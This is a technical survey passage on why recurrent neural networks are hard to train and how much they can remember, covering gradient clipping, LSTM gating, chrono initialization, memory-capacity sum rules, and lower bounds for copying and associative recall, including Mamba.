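The theorem covers storage in hyperbolic attractors, stable states that nearby states approach exponentially fast. It doesn't prove that training is impossible, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried other search methods, including simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the parameters and accepts some that increase the error. It did well on all three test problems but took about ten times as much training as the other methods. That much extra training is manageable for a network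 with 25 parameters but impractical for one with millions.

### Clipping large gradients

Exploding gradients have a cheap remedy. Pascanu and colleagues compute the length of the whole gradient g, and if it exceeds a threshold c they replace g with

(c/‖g‖) g

Clipping shrinks the step without changing its direction. To see why this helps, suppose a state starts at 1 and is multiplied by w at each of 50 steps. At w = 1.1, the derivative of the final state with respect to w is 50 × 1.1^49, or about 5,300, and the second derivative is about 238,000. The slope changes so fast that it is a poor guide to the loss even a short distance away. Pascanu and colleagues picture the loss as a wide valley with a steep wall. An ordinary gradient step taken at the wall moves the parameters far across the valley, while a clipped step leaves them close to the wall, where training can continue. They hypothesize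 that steep slopes and high curvature also occur together in general networks, as they do in this example.

Clipping cannot repair a vanishing gradient, since it multiplies near and distant contributions by the same number. Pascanu and colleagues trained networks to report the order of two symbols separated by long stretches of distractors, and clipping alone failed on sequences longer than 20 steps. They then added a penalty on any step at which the error signal changed length:

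Ω = Σ_k (‖J_{k+1}ᵀ e_{k+1}‖ / ‖e_{k+1}‖ − 1)²

With both methods, training succeeded in every run on sequences of up to 200 steps. But the penalty makes the network more sensitive to every input, including irrelevant ones that it then has to learn to ignore. It also moves the network towards the boundaries between its stable states, where gradients explode, so the penalty has to be combined with clipping.

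### The LSTM cell

In *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber followed the second of the 1991 ideas and changed the architecture. Their cell adds new content to its old value instead of passing the old value through a weight matrix and a tanh. The form in common use today is

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t tanh(W_c x_t + V_c h_{t−1} + b_c)

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

The input gate i_t, forget gate f_t and output gate o_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from x_t and h_{t−1}. The derivative along the direct path from one cell value to the next is f_t. The 1997 cell had no forget gate, which is equivalent to setting f_t = 1, so an error signal could travel back along this path at constant strength.

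A cell with f_t = 1 avoids the latching dilemma because it has no attractor, so it neither shrinks nor enlarges differences. It also cannot correct noise already stored in it. The input gate has to keep noise out, but a sigmoid gate never closes completely. If i_t stays at 0.01 and each of 1,000 steps contributes +1 or −1 at random, the cell drifts by about 0.01 × √1000, or 0.3. If all the contributions have the same sign, it drifts by 10.

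The cell state c_{t−1} also affects c_t indirectly, through h_{t−1} and the next gates. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cut the error signal along these indirect paths during training. Backpropagating through every path gives the exact gradient, but the indirect paths can make it explode. Gradient clipping remains useful because, as Pascanu and colleagues note, the LSTM has no explicit mechanism to prevent this.

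In *Learning to Forget* (2000), Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins showed that if a cell only adds to its value, that value may grow until the network breaks down on a continuous stream with no marked reset points. They introduced the forget gate so that the network could learn when to reset itself, and it then solved continual tasks on which the original LSTM had failed. However, the gate also lets the error signal decay again. At f_t = 0.99, only 37% of the signal remains after 100 steps. The network can reduce this decay by holding the gate closer to 1 until a reset is due, but it has to learn to do so from error signals that pass through the same gate.

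### Setting the gates to the expected time scale

An untrained forget gate with a bias of 0 has a value f of about 0.5, so about a thousandth of the signal remains after ten steps. Practitioners often start the bias at 1 or 2 instead, which raises f to about 0.73 or 0.88. The forgetting time, 1/(1 − f), is then roughly 4 or 8 steps, which is still far too short for a gap of 1,000 steps.

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derive a better starting value from a simple requirement: if a class of networks can handle some data, it should also handle the same data slowed down. The classical network fails this test. Even a fixed number of blanks between inputs can put an easy task beyond its reach. To describe data slowed by a factor of ten, a network should make a tenth of its usual change at each step:

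h_{t+1} = α tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_t + b) + (1 − α) h_t, with α = 0.1

If the speed of the data varies, α must vary too, and the network has to compute it from the input. The computed value is a gate g_t, and 1 − g_t is the matching forget gate. This derivation of gates uses only the requirement about time and doesn't depend on gradients. The forgetting time is about 1/g_t, so a cell meant to remember for T steps should start with its forget gate f near 1 − 1/T and its input gate i near 1/T. Since the gates are sigmoids, the forget bias should start at log(T − 1) and the input bias at −log(T − 1). For T = 1,000, the forget bias is 6.9.

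Tallec and Ollivier's "chrono initialization" draws a separate T for each cell, uniformly up to the longest expected gap, T_max. Training can then change the resulting biases. In their experiments, the method helped a lot on artificial tasks with long gaps, and little or not at all where short gaps dominated. Focusing on the forget gate seems right. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) cites two later analyses, under more general conditions, in which that gate largely controls an LSTM's time scale.

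Chrono initialization requires someone to know T_max. Its uniform distribution also gives most cells long forgetting times. With T_max = 1,000, half of them start with forgetting times above 500 and fewer than 1% with times below 10. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) criticizes this skew and adds that nearly all the gates start saturated, on the flat part of the sigmoid. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.001 at f = 0.999, compared with 0.25 at f = 0.5, so the gate's own parameters learn about 250 times more slowly from the same error. The paper recommends chrono initialization mainly for tasks with long gaps and sequences of nearly fixed length, or where someone can tune T_max and the learning rate.

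Chrono initialization sets gate biases but not the scale of the recurrent weights. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) derives a critical value for that scale and finds that the chrono time scales cancel out of the formula. The critical value still depends on the output gate's bias, which chrono initialization doesn't specify.

### Orthogonal and unitary transitions

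Another approach keeps the weight matrix but constrains it to preserve the length of any vector it multiplies. Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, do this because they only rotate or reflect vectors. Unitary matrices are the equivalent for complex numbers. In a linear network with such a transition matrix, an error signal has exactly the same length after 1,000 steps as at the start.

A tanh activation breaks this guarantee because its slope shrinks the gradient at each step. If the state values are around 0.3, the slope is 0.91, so over 100 steps the gradient is multiplied by about 0.91^100, or 0.00008. The guarantee therefore needs a linear update or an activation function that preserves length. Training must also keep W orthogonal, which an ordinary gradient step does not do. One way is to train a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and set W = e^A, which is always orthogonal.

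Tallec and Ollivier object that such constraints either add computation or limit what the network can represent, and that they make useless information difficult to forget. The last objection seems the most serious, because a linear orthogonal network keeps every input, including noise, at full strength. It can reduce the influence of an old input only by adding something that cancels it. Since the state has a fixed size, the old inputs eventually overlap. The latch, by contrast, discards small disturbances and loses its gradient along with them.

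### Sensitivity without exploding gradients

Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) argue in *Recurrent neural networks* that a network can be very hard to train even when error signals neither vanish nor explode as they pass back through it. The network applies the same parameters at every step, so a small change to one of them alters every update. The longer the network remembers, the more of these alterations remain in its state. Zucchet and Orvieto call this the "curse of memory", a phrase they borrow from Li and colleagues, who used it for a different problem in approximation.

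Their basic example is one linear unit, h_{t+1} = λh_t + x_{t+1}, with λ between 0 and 1. Differentiating with respect to λ gives

dh_{t+1}/dλ = λ dh_t/dλ + h_t

The derivative accumulates the state, which itself accumulates the inputs. For independent inputs of variance 1, the mean square of the state is 1/(1 − λ²), and the mean square of the derivative is (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³. The table gives the square roots of both, followed by the sensitivity after two corrections described below.

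| λ | Typical state | Sensitivity to λ | With scaled inputs | With scaled inputs and a new parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 16 | 7.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 501 | 71 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 22 | 15,800 | 707 | 0.71 |

No factor in any of these networks exceeds 1. Yet raising λ by 0.0001 changes the state by about 7% of its typical size at λ = 0.999, compared with 0.07% at λ = 0.9. If the unit is trained to imitate another unit with the same λ, the curvature of the loss at the solution equals the mean square sensitivity of the state to λ. Plain gradient descent is stable there only if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature, which is about 0.008 at λ = 0.9 and 8 × 10⁻⁹ at λ = 0.999. Correlated inputs increase the sensitivity.

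The first correction multiplies the inputs by √(1 − λ²), which keeps the state's typical size at 1. The calculation treats this multiplier as a constant when differentiating. The second correction is a reparameterization like Wang and Li's, with λ = exp(−e^ν), so a given change in ν changes λ less the closer λ is to 1. Together they make the sensitivity almost independent of memory length. With correlated inputs, they reduce the growth in sensitivity but don't remove it.

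These corrections need direct access to each λ. A diagonal recurrence provides it because each component of the state has its own λ and doesn't affect the other components. In a full weight matrix, the eigenvalues play the role of λ, but each entry typically affects all of them. No single entry controls how long the network remembers, so there is no simple quantity to reparameterize.

Diagonal recurrences also suit Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size of each parameter separately. Zucchet and Orvieto computed the curvature of the loss for small networks with full and diagonal recurrences, and found nearly the same range of values in both. In the diagonal network, the most sensitive directions involved only a few parameters, so Adam could take small steps in those and larger steps in the rest. In the full network, the sensitive directions were spread over many parameters, so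 Adam had to take small steps in almost every parameter.

To test the effect in practice, they trained networks with 64 state variables to imitate random linear networks with ten. A diagonal model called the LRU, which uses both corrections, did much better on long memories than a full linear network, even though it had a tenth of the parameters. When they changed the full network into the LRU in stages, most of the gain came from restricting the full matrix to small blocks along the diagonal. The restriction slightly reduces what the network can represent, so the improvement must come from easier training.

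Many state-space models use complex values of λ, whose angle makes the state oscillate, and the sensitivity to that angle still explodes as the memory lengthens. Adding more units also makes the curvature less diagonal, which reduces Adam's advantage. The theory assumes a linear, diagonal recurrence, but gated networks seem to behave similarly at the start of training. Zucchet and Orvieto found that gradient size hardly depended on the time scale in a four-block language model built from GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) with chrono initialization. This is good evidence about gradients at initialization, but weaker evidence about them after thousands of updates.

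### The cost of long training runs

Even when gradients neither vanish nor explode, backpropagation through time must store data for the backward pass, and the amount grows with the length of the sequence. A layer with 131,072 state values, the size in Lindqvist and Orvieto's models, would need to store about 537 million values for 4,096 tokens if the program kept every state. The program can instead keep every 64th state and recompute the others one block at a time. This holds at most about 128 states in memory at once and adds roughly one extra forward pass. Storage still grows with sequence length, however, and the program can't update the parameters until the sequence ends.

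Real-time recurrent learning removes the backward pass. It carries a matrix P_t = ds_t/dθ forwards with the state:

P_t = J_t P_{t−1} + ∂F/∂θ

Multiplying ∂L_t/∂s_t by P_t gives the gradient of the current loss, so the program can discard all earlier states. But P_t is large. A fully connected network with n state numbers has n² recurrent weights, so P_t has n³ entries and updating it takes about n⁴ multiplications. For n = 1,000, that means storing a billion numbers and doing a trillion multiplications per step, compared with about a million multiplications to run the network.

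A diagonal recurrence removes nearly all of this overhead. Each λ affects only its own state number, so the method needs only one extra number per λ, which follows the same recursion as the sensitivity above. In 1994, Bengio and colleagues mentioned a method of this kind for units that feed back only to themselves, and warned that such networks have limited ability to store general sequences. The reduction is also smaller when layers are stacked, because parameters in a lower layer affect the states of every layer above. Real-time recurrent learning computes the same gradient as backpropagation through time, so the same contributions vanish in both. If the program updates the parameters during the run, P_t also includes derivatives computed with their earlier values, and the gradient is no longer exact.

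Truncated backpropagation needs much less storage than full backpropagation. It divides a long sequence into windows and carries the state from each window to the next, but stops the error signal at the start of each window. The storage needed therefore depends on the length of the window rather than the length of the whole sequence.

Suppose truncated backpropagation uses a window of 100 steps, and the input at step 20 determines the correct output at step 520. The network is a single unit, s_t = λs_{t−1} + wx_t, with λ = 0.999 and w = 0.5. The input at step 20 is 1, all other inputs are 0, and the output at step 520 should be 1. The state carries information about the input across every window boundary and is 0.30 at step 520, so the loss ½(s_520 − 1)² produces an error signal of −0.70. The last window begins at step 501, and truncated backpropagation treats the state from step 500 as a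 constant.

| Parameter | Full gradient | Truncated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| w, which writes the fact | −0.42 | 0 |
| λ, which retains it | −106 | −4.2 |

The truncated gradient still pushes λ toward retention, because the error passes back through the last 20 steps and the same λ acts at every step, but it is only 4% of the full gradient. The truncated gradient for w is exactly zero, because the only step at which w had a useful effect lies outside the window. If w starts at 0, the state never contains the fact and the truncated gradient for λ is zero too, so the network learns nothing. The full gradient for w would be −0.61, enough to start learning. Passing the error back a full 100 steps from each output would raise the truncated gradient for λ to 20% of its full value, but the gradient for w would still be zero.

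In a larger network, w also handles other inputs, whose short-range errors may change it in ways that erase the fact, and nothing in the gradient opposes this. These errors may also help preserve the fact, but only if similar facts sometimes matter within the 100-step training window. If they matter after 50 steps, for example, training can reward storing them, and a slow enough decay will then preserve them for 500. Bengio and colleagues saw a related benefit when they began training on short sequences, which quickly brought the parameters close to a solution.

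## Theory: how many past inputs a linear network can hold

A network with random, untrained connections can carry a trace of its past inputs, because each input changes the state and the change takes a while to fade. In 2001 Herbert Jaeger proposed the capacity measure described in the first section, which is the sum, over all delays, of a score for how well a linear readout recovers the input at that delay. For linear networks, this sum can be calculated exactly.

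### Jaeger's measure

Jaeger worked with echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the linear readouts, one for each delay. Jaeger's *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks* describes a test on 20 tanh units, with inputs drawn independently between −0.5 and 0.5.

With input weights of ±0.1, the mean squared error at a delay of 20 was 0.12, worse than the 0.083 from always outputting zero. Reducing the input weights to ±0.001 lowered the error to 0.0063. The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero, so small inputs make the network nearly linear, and linear networks do best on this test. Jaeger proved that a random linear network of N units reaches the maximum memory capacity, N, with probability one.

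### The sum rule

White, Lee and Sompolinsky give a short derivation in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*. Their network is

x(n) = W x(n−1) + v s(n) + z(n)

where x(n) is the state, s(n) is an independent random input with mean 0 and variance 1, v is a vector of length 1 that feeds the input in, and z(n) is noise with variance ε in each unit. After k steps, an input contributes its value times the vector p_k = W^k v. The best linear readout for that delay has weights C⁻¹p_k, where C is the covariance matrix of the state. Its score, called the memory function, is

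m(k) = p_kᵀ C⁻¹ p_k

Without noise, all the variation in the state comes from the inputs, so C = Σ_k p_k p_kᵀ. Since pᵀC⁻¹p equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of C⁻¹ppᵀ,

Σ_k m(k) = tr(C⁻¹ Σ_k p_k p_kᵀ) = tr(C⁻¹C) = N

The recurrent matrix W no longer appears in the result. The derivation requires C to be invertible, which means inputs must reach every direction of the state. Where they don't, the capacity is the number of linearly independent vectors among v, Wv, …, W^(N−1)v, as Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) prove in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*. For example, two unconnected units with the same decay rate hold the same running sum, up to scale, so together they add only one to the capacity.

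The upper limit of N also applies to nonlinear networks with linear readouts. One can rewrite the network's state as N uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1. Independent past inputs can together explain at most all of a number's variance, so each number adds at most 1 to the memory capacity. The limit is higher for correlated inputs, because a readout can partly estimate an input from its neighbours. If the correlation halves with each time step between inputs, the limit that Gonon and colleagues derive is 3N.

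### Reaching further back costs accuracy

When total memory capacity is fixed, a network can recall older inputs only by recalling others less well. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, analyze this tradeoff for a ring of N units. At every step, each unit passes its value to the next, multiplied by a decay rate ρ, and the new input enters at the first unit. After N steps, an old input returns to the first unit, and a new input is added to it.

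Write r = ρ^(2N) for the share of an input's power that survives one lap. The score is 1 − r for each of the latest N inputs, r(1 − r) for each of the N before those, r²(1 − r) for the next N, and so on. These add up to 1 per unit, whatever ρ is. With 400 units:

| Decay rate ρ | Delays 0–399 | Delays 400–799 | Delays 800–1,199 | Sum over all delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 | 400 |
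| 0.999 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 400 |
| 0.9999 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 400 |

At ρ = 0.9999, inputs thousands of steps old still leave a trace, but the readout can barely recover the latest one. Jaeger found a similar pattern in a nearly orthogonal network of 400 units. At a decay rate of 0.999, its scores started at only about 0.5 and extended far beyond 400 steps, with a total close to 400.

A linear network cannot forget recent inputs and still remember older ones, because Jaeger also proved that its score never increases with delay. So if the network scores at least one half on the input from k steps ago, it does so on all newer inputs too, and the sum rule then limits the horizon at that threshold to 2N steps.

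### Noise

Noise lowers the total to N − ε tr(C⁻¹C_n), where C_n = Σ_k W^k(W^k)ᵀ describes how noise builds up in the state. White and colleagues define the temporal capacity k_C as the first delay whose score is below one half, which makes it a memory horizon with a stated threshold.

Their first design is a shift register that multiplies the power of its contents by α at each step. In the distributed version, each stored input is a pattern across all the units, so losing one unit doesn't break the chain. The memory function is

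m(k) = α^k / (α^k + ε(1 − α^(k+1))/(1 − α)) for k < N

and zero for longer delays. The term α^k is what remains of the input's power, and the term with ε is the noise the input has picked up on the way. The scores are highest as α approaches 1, where the formula becomes 1/(1 + ε(k+1)). With noise of 0.01, the temporal capacity is then 100 steps, provided the register is at least that long.

A random orthogonal network, W = √α O with O orthogonal, has no end where old noise can drop out. The noise circulates in every direction until it decays. For a large network with fixed ε and α,

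m(k) = α^k / (α^k + ε/(1 − α))

The score reaches one half at k = ln(ε/(1 − α)) / ln α. With noise of 0.01:

| α | Score of the newest input | Temporal capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.973 | 0.73 | 37 |
| 0.98 | 0.67 | 35 |
| 0.985 | 0.60 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 |

A small α makes the network forget quickly, while a large α lets noise accumulate. When noise is low, the best choice is α ≈ 1 − eε, where e ≈ 2.718, and the temporal capacity is then about 1/(eε). For ε = 0.01, this gives α ≈ 0.973 and a capacity of about 37 steps.

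This result does not depend on the number of units. A network with a thousand units and one with a million both reach back 37 steps. The scores add up to about 48 in both cases, because the additional units add directions that contain noise and almost no signal.

For the horizon to grow in proportion to N, the noise power in each unit has to shrink as 1/N. In the shift register with α near 1, an input arrives with power 1 and picks up noise of power ε at each step. After N steps the noise power is Nε, which exceeds the signal power unless ε is below about 1/N. In the orthogonal network, 1/(eε) can grow in proportion to N only if ε shrinks as 1/N.

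The formula 1/(eε) fails when the noise is that low, because old inputs then interfere with new ones. With 400 units and noise of 0.0001, it gives 3,679 steps, but the sum rule allows at most 800. White and colleagues found that capacity in that case was highest at α = 0.98.

Whether capacity grows in proportion to N seems to depend on the connection matrix being orthogonal or forming a chain. Capacity did not grow this way when White and colleagues simulated matrices with independent Gaussian entries. Without noise, such a network can in principle hold N inputs, but the readout weights needed to recover them grow exponentially with N.

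### Feedforward chains

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, asked which connections best preserve a signal against noise. Their Fisher memory curve J(k) is the signal-to-noise ratio of an input in the network's state k steps after it arrived, divided by its signal-to-noise ratio on arrival. In a single unit, the input's power after k steps is α^k and the accumulated noise is ε/(1 − α), so J(k) = α^k(1 − α). The sum of J(k) over all delays is 1 for any α.

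The total is also exactly 1 for every normal network, meaning one whose eigenvectors are at right angles to each other. This includes every network with a symmetric or orthogonal weight matrix. A normal network can spread its signal-to-noise ratio over more delays but cannot increase the total.

This explains why adding units to the orthogonal network doesn't help. A score of one half requires a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 1, so J(k) must be at least ε. If the values of J(k) sum to 1, at most 1/ε delays can meet that condition, or 100 at ε = 0.01. The orthogonal network reaches only 37 because its J(k) decays exponentially, which puts more of the total than necessary at short delays.

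Networks that are not normal can do better, up to a total of N. Take a chain in which each unit feeds only the next and multiplies the signal's power by g. Noise that enters with the signal grows along with it, but noise that enters later is added to a signal that is already larger. The curve is

J(k) = g^k / (1 + g + … + g^k)

For a chain of 1,000 units, with noise of 0.01 in the last column:

| Power gain g | Sum of J(k) | Score of the input 500 steps back |
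|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 501 | 0.98 |

As the chain gets longer, the total levels off for gains below 1, grows as log N at a gain of 1, and grows in proportion to N for gains above 1, according to Ganguli's slides, *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*. The links of the chain can be patterns across many units, as in the distributed shift register, so the wiring may look fully recurrent. Ganguli and colleagues show that a network reaching the limit of N must contain a hidden chain of this kind. It must also amplify its input faster than linearly for a time of order N, and the input must enter along a matching direction.

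No physical unit can amplify a signal for long, because at g = 2 the power grows by a factor of 10³⁰ in 100 steps. If the units saturate, the total capacity can grow only as √N. A network can reach this rate by spreading the amplified signal over more units instead of driving each one harder. If layer k has about k units, L layers need about L²/2 units and give a capacity proportional to L. In Ganguli's example, a chain of 135 layers used about 9,000 units to hold a sequence for 135 steps.

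### Memory against nonlinear processing

A nonlinear network usually falls short of N on Jaeger's measure, because some of the variance in its state comes from products and powers of past inputs. In *Information processing capacity of dynamical systems*, Dambre, Verstraeten and colleagues (2012) account for these terms by training readouts to reconstruct a set of mutually uncorrelated functions of past inputs, including the inputs themselves. The total capacity over the full set cannot exceed the number of linearly independent state variables, and it equals that number if the system's memory fades. More capacity for nonlinear functions therefore leaves less for linear recall. Dambre and colleagues found this trade-off in simulations of a recurrent network, the logistic map and a reaction-diffusion system.

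Suppose two past inputs, a and b, are each +1 or −1 at random. A state that holds a and b has a linear memory capacity of 2, while a state that holds a and the product ab has a linear memory capacity of 1, because ab is uncorrelated with either input. The second state has lost no information, since multiplying its two numbers gives b, but a linear readout cannot recover b from it.

In *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks*, Iacob and Dambre (2024) report both strong nonlinearity and long memory in networks where signals take longer to travel between more distant units. This doesn't contradict the limit, because signals in transit are also part of the network's state, which therefore has more variables than the network has units.

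Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, prove that a fixed network can have a memory capacity of N or of 1 depending only on how large its inputs are. Their proof uses inputs of +σ or −σ and an activation function that is exactly linear near zero and exactly flat far from it. Small inputs keep every unit in the linear part, while large ones push every unit into the flat part, so the state depends only on the sign of the newest input. In simulations with 30 units, capacity fell from nearly 30 to 1 for some types of matrix as the inputs grew.

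They conclude that the measure has "no practical value". That seems too strong for networks with noise, where shrinking the inputs would make them harder to recover. Such networks should have a best input scale, and comparing them at their best scales could still be useful. But we can learn little about a nonlinear network from its capacity if the input scale isn't reported.

### Numerical errors in published capacities

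If almost every random linear network has a capacity of exactly N, searching for a better design gains nothing. Yet many papers have reported capacities above or below N, and some recommended particular designs, such as sparse connections, on that basis. In *Memory of recurrent networks*, Ballarin and colleagues trace the discrepancies to two kinds of numerical error.

Simulations tend to overestimate memory capacity. With only T samples, the network's N state values correlate to some extent with any past input by chance, which adds roughly N/T to the score at each delay, including delays the network has forgotten. For 100 units and 500 delays, the total excess is about 69 with 1,000 samples and about 5 with 10,000.

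Calculating the scores directly from the formula tends to underestimate them, because it requires inverting C. In a typical random network, the vectors v, Wv, W²v, … soon point in almost the same directions, and the part of each vector that is not a combination of earlier ones shrinks faster than exponentially. Ordinary computer arithmetic has about 16 digits of precision and treats the smallest of these parts as zero. Jaeger had already encountered a related problem in a random linear network of 400 units, which scored about 120 because of rounding errors in the state updates.

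The proposed remedy avoids the inversion by putting the vectors v, Wv, W²v, … side by side in a matrix K and factoring it as K = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal. The tiny numbers are all in Σ, which cancels out of the formula, and the scores are the diagonal entries of VVᵀ. A refined version averages the scores over many random choices of v, which is legitimate because Ballarin and colleagues prove that v has no effect on the scores when there is no noise. The diagonal of VVᵀ always sums to N when V has N columns, so the method's agreement with theory on the total is not independent evidence for that total, which has to be established by the proof.

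The correction concerns exact capacity, which a real network may not be able to use in full. Rounding errors act like noise in the state, so a readout can't recover information from directions in which the state varies by less than the rounding error. Jaeger's figure of 120 is wrong as an estimate of exact capacity, but it may fairly describe what those 400 units could hold on that computer.

### Discrete tokens and trained networks

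A linear readout can greatly underestimate what a state holds when the inputs are discrete. Consider one unit that receives random bits:

x_t = x_{t−1}/2 + b_t

Its linear capacity is 1, with scores of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and so on. But the binary digits of x_t are the input bits, newest first, so a nonlinear decoder could read about 50 of them from a standard double-precision number. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would make all but the newest few unreadable.

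Inputs that are mostly zero offer a similar advantage. According to Ganguli, if a fraction f of the inputs is nonzero, a decoder that searches for a sparse input sequence to explain the state can recover on the order of N/(f log(1/f)) past inputs. This is more than N when f is small. Tokens come from a fixed list, so the sum rule doesn't limit how many of them a state of N numbers can hold.

A large linear capacity may also be of little use for remembering tokens. For Gaussian inputs, a score of one half means the readout gives half a bit of information about the input, but identifying one of 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits. A network that spreads its capacity thinly over many delays might not be able to identify the token at any of them.

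Jaeger's capacity test uses random numbers as input, so it doesn't measure how well a trained network selects what to keep. The latch from the first section has a linear capacity of at most 1, but its horizon is unlimited because only write instructions change its state, and a stream of random numbers contains no such instructions. In models whose decay rates depend on the input, random numbers would also set those rates more or less at random, so the test wouldn't show what the model keeps when processing text. Jaeger's readouts also recover an input by its age, whereas a language model often has to retrieve it by content, for example by looking up the value that belongs to a given key.

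Good recall also does not imply good prediction. Independent inputs are unpredictable, so every network has a forecasting capacity of zero on them, even one with a memory capacity of N. For correlated inputs, Gonon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that linear networks optimized for memory do not necessarily forecast well, or vice versa. Optimization can still reduce the number of units needed for either task. In *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks* (2017), random networks needed about five units to reliably match one optimized unit.

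## Theory: how many bits recall and copying require

A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values, so it can distinguish at most 2^b histories. This limits how many tokens the state can hold, which the sum rule for linear readouts does not.

There are V^L different strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of V. A network can copy all of them exactly only if V^L is at most 2^b, which means

L ≤ b / log₂ V

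A network whose state consists of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers can store at most 16,384 bits. Each random token from a vocabulary of 8,192 carries 13 bits, so the network can copy at most 1,260 of them. More parameters, more training or more computation per token would not change this limit.

### Copying random strings

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn the count into a statement about error rates. Their theorem covers any model with a finite set S of states, a rule for updating the state and a rule for choosing the output. The model reads L random tokens from an alphabet of D, then a marker, and has to output the whole string. The probability that it makes a mistake somewhere is at least

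1 − |S| / D^L

After the marker, the model's only input is its own output, so its state at that point determines everything it will write. Each state produces one string, so the model can copy at most |S| of the D^L equally likely strings correctly.

The limit is abrupt. In the example above, the theorem allows perfect copying of 1,260 tokens. At 1,261 tokens the success rate is at most 1 in 512, and at 1,262 it is at most about 1 in 4 million. These rates are for flawless copies, so a model that fails could still get most of the individual tokens right.

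Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer Transformer that copies by lookup. At each step it takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same n tokens in the input, and outputs the token that follows them there. The method can fail only if some run of n tokens occurs twice. For random strings, the probability of such a repeat is below L²D^(−n), or about 0.3% for 1,000 random letters and n = 6. The Transformer's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of L, but its key-value cache still grows in proportion to L. The counting argument also applies to the cache, which Jelassi and colleagues point out is within logarithmic factors of the smallest memory that could work.

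Trained recurrent models usually fail long before they reach the counting limit. If each number in the state takes 16 bits and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, a single layer of Lindqvist and Orvieto's models would have room for about 134,000 random tokens, yet the models needed extra training to copy 4,096.

### Recall by key

In associative recall, the network has to return only the value paired with each queried key. For example, after the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, the correct answers to the queries A, C, F, E and B are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* that any recurrent model that solves this task needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to the length of the input, so recall does not need much less memory than copying.

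The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something together. In a standard argument of this type, Alice has a table of n random bits, and Bob wants to know the bit in a particular row. Alice may send him one message. If a recurrent model could solve recall with a small state, Alice could run it over her table and send Bob the state, and Bob could continue the run with his query. But Alice doesn't know which row Bob wants, so her message, and therefore the state, must have a length proportional to n. Even if Bob may be wrong 10% of the time, the message needs 0.53 bits per row.

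The argument depends on Alice sending her message before Bob names his row. If Bob named it first, Alice would need to send only one bit. Similarly, a model that reads the question before the document can discard everything except the answer. Arora and colleagues also assume that the entries of the state are bounded. Counting in bits makes sense only at finite precision, since a single number with unlimited digits could hold the whole table.

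A model with enough bits can still fail if it has too few layers. Arora and colleagues prove this for some gated convolutions, which combine filters with multiplication. If the filters don't depend on the input, the required number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of bits per token. Attention can solve the task with a constant number of layers.

### How Mamba stores facts

These lower bounds do not show how close a real architecture can come to them. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a simplified Mamba with one layer and no gates, decay or nonlinearities. This model applies linear attention after a short convolution that combines each token with the one before it. The convolution keeps the key available when its value arrives, and the layer adds their product to its matrix.

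If every token had its own coordinate, the matrix would be an ordinary lookup table and recall would be perfect, but for 8,192 tokens the table would have about 67 million entries. Mamba instead gives each key a vector of N numbers and each value a vector of D numbers, with N and D far smaller than the vocabulary. Koren and colleagues call this hashing, because the model compresses each token into a short code that it can compare with other codes. The codes only need to be nearly at right angles, so there can be far more than N of them. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, V vectors can have pairwise dot products no larger than ε if N is at least a constant times (log V)/ε².

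Suppose the model has stored N_f facts and receives the key k_m as a query. Its score for a candidate value v_p is

Σ_i (v_p · v_i)(k_i · k_m)

The matching fact adds about 1 to the score of the right value. Every other fact adds the product of two small numbers, typically of size 1/√D and 1/√N. These products have random signs, so together they make noise of typical size

σ = √(N_f / (ND))

The right value has to outscore V − 1 wrong ones, and the largest of V noise terms is about σ√(2 ln V). The probability of correct recall is therefore about

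Φ(√(ND/N_f) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, with Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(2) = 97.7%. The formula assumes many more facts than N or D. It gives the following values for ND/N_f, the size of the matrix per fact.

| Vocabulary | Numbers per fact for 50% recall | Numbers per fact for 97.7% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.9 | 32.8 |
| 8,192 | 18.0 | 39.0 |
| 65,536 | 22.2 | 45.0 |

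Twice as many facts need twice as large a matrix. A vocabulary 64 times as large needs only 37% more for reliable recall.

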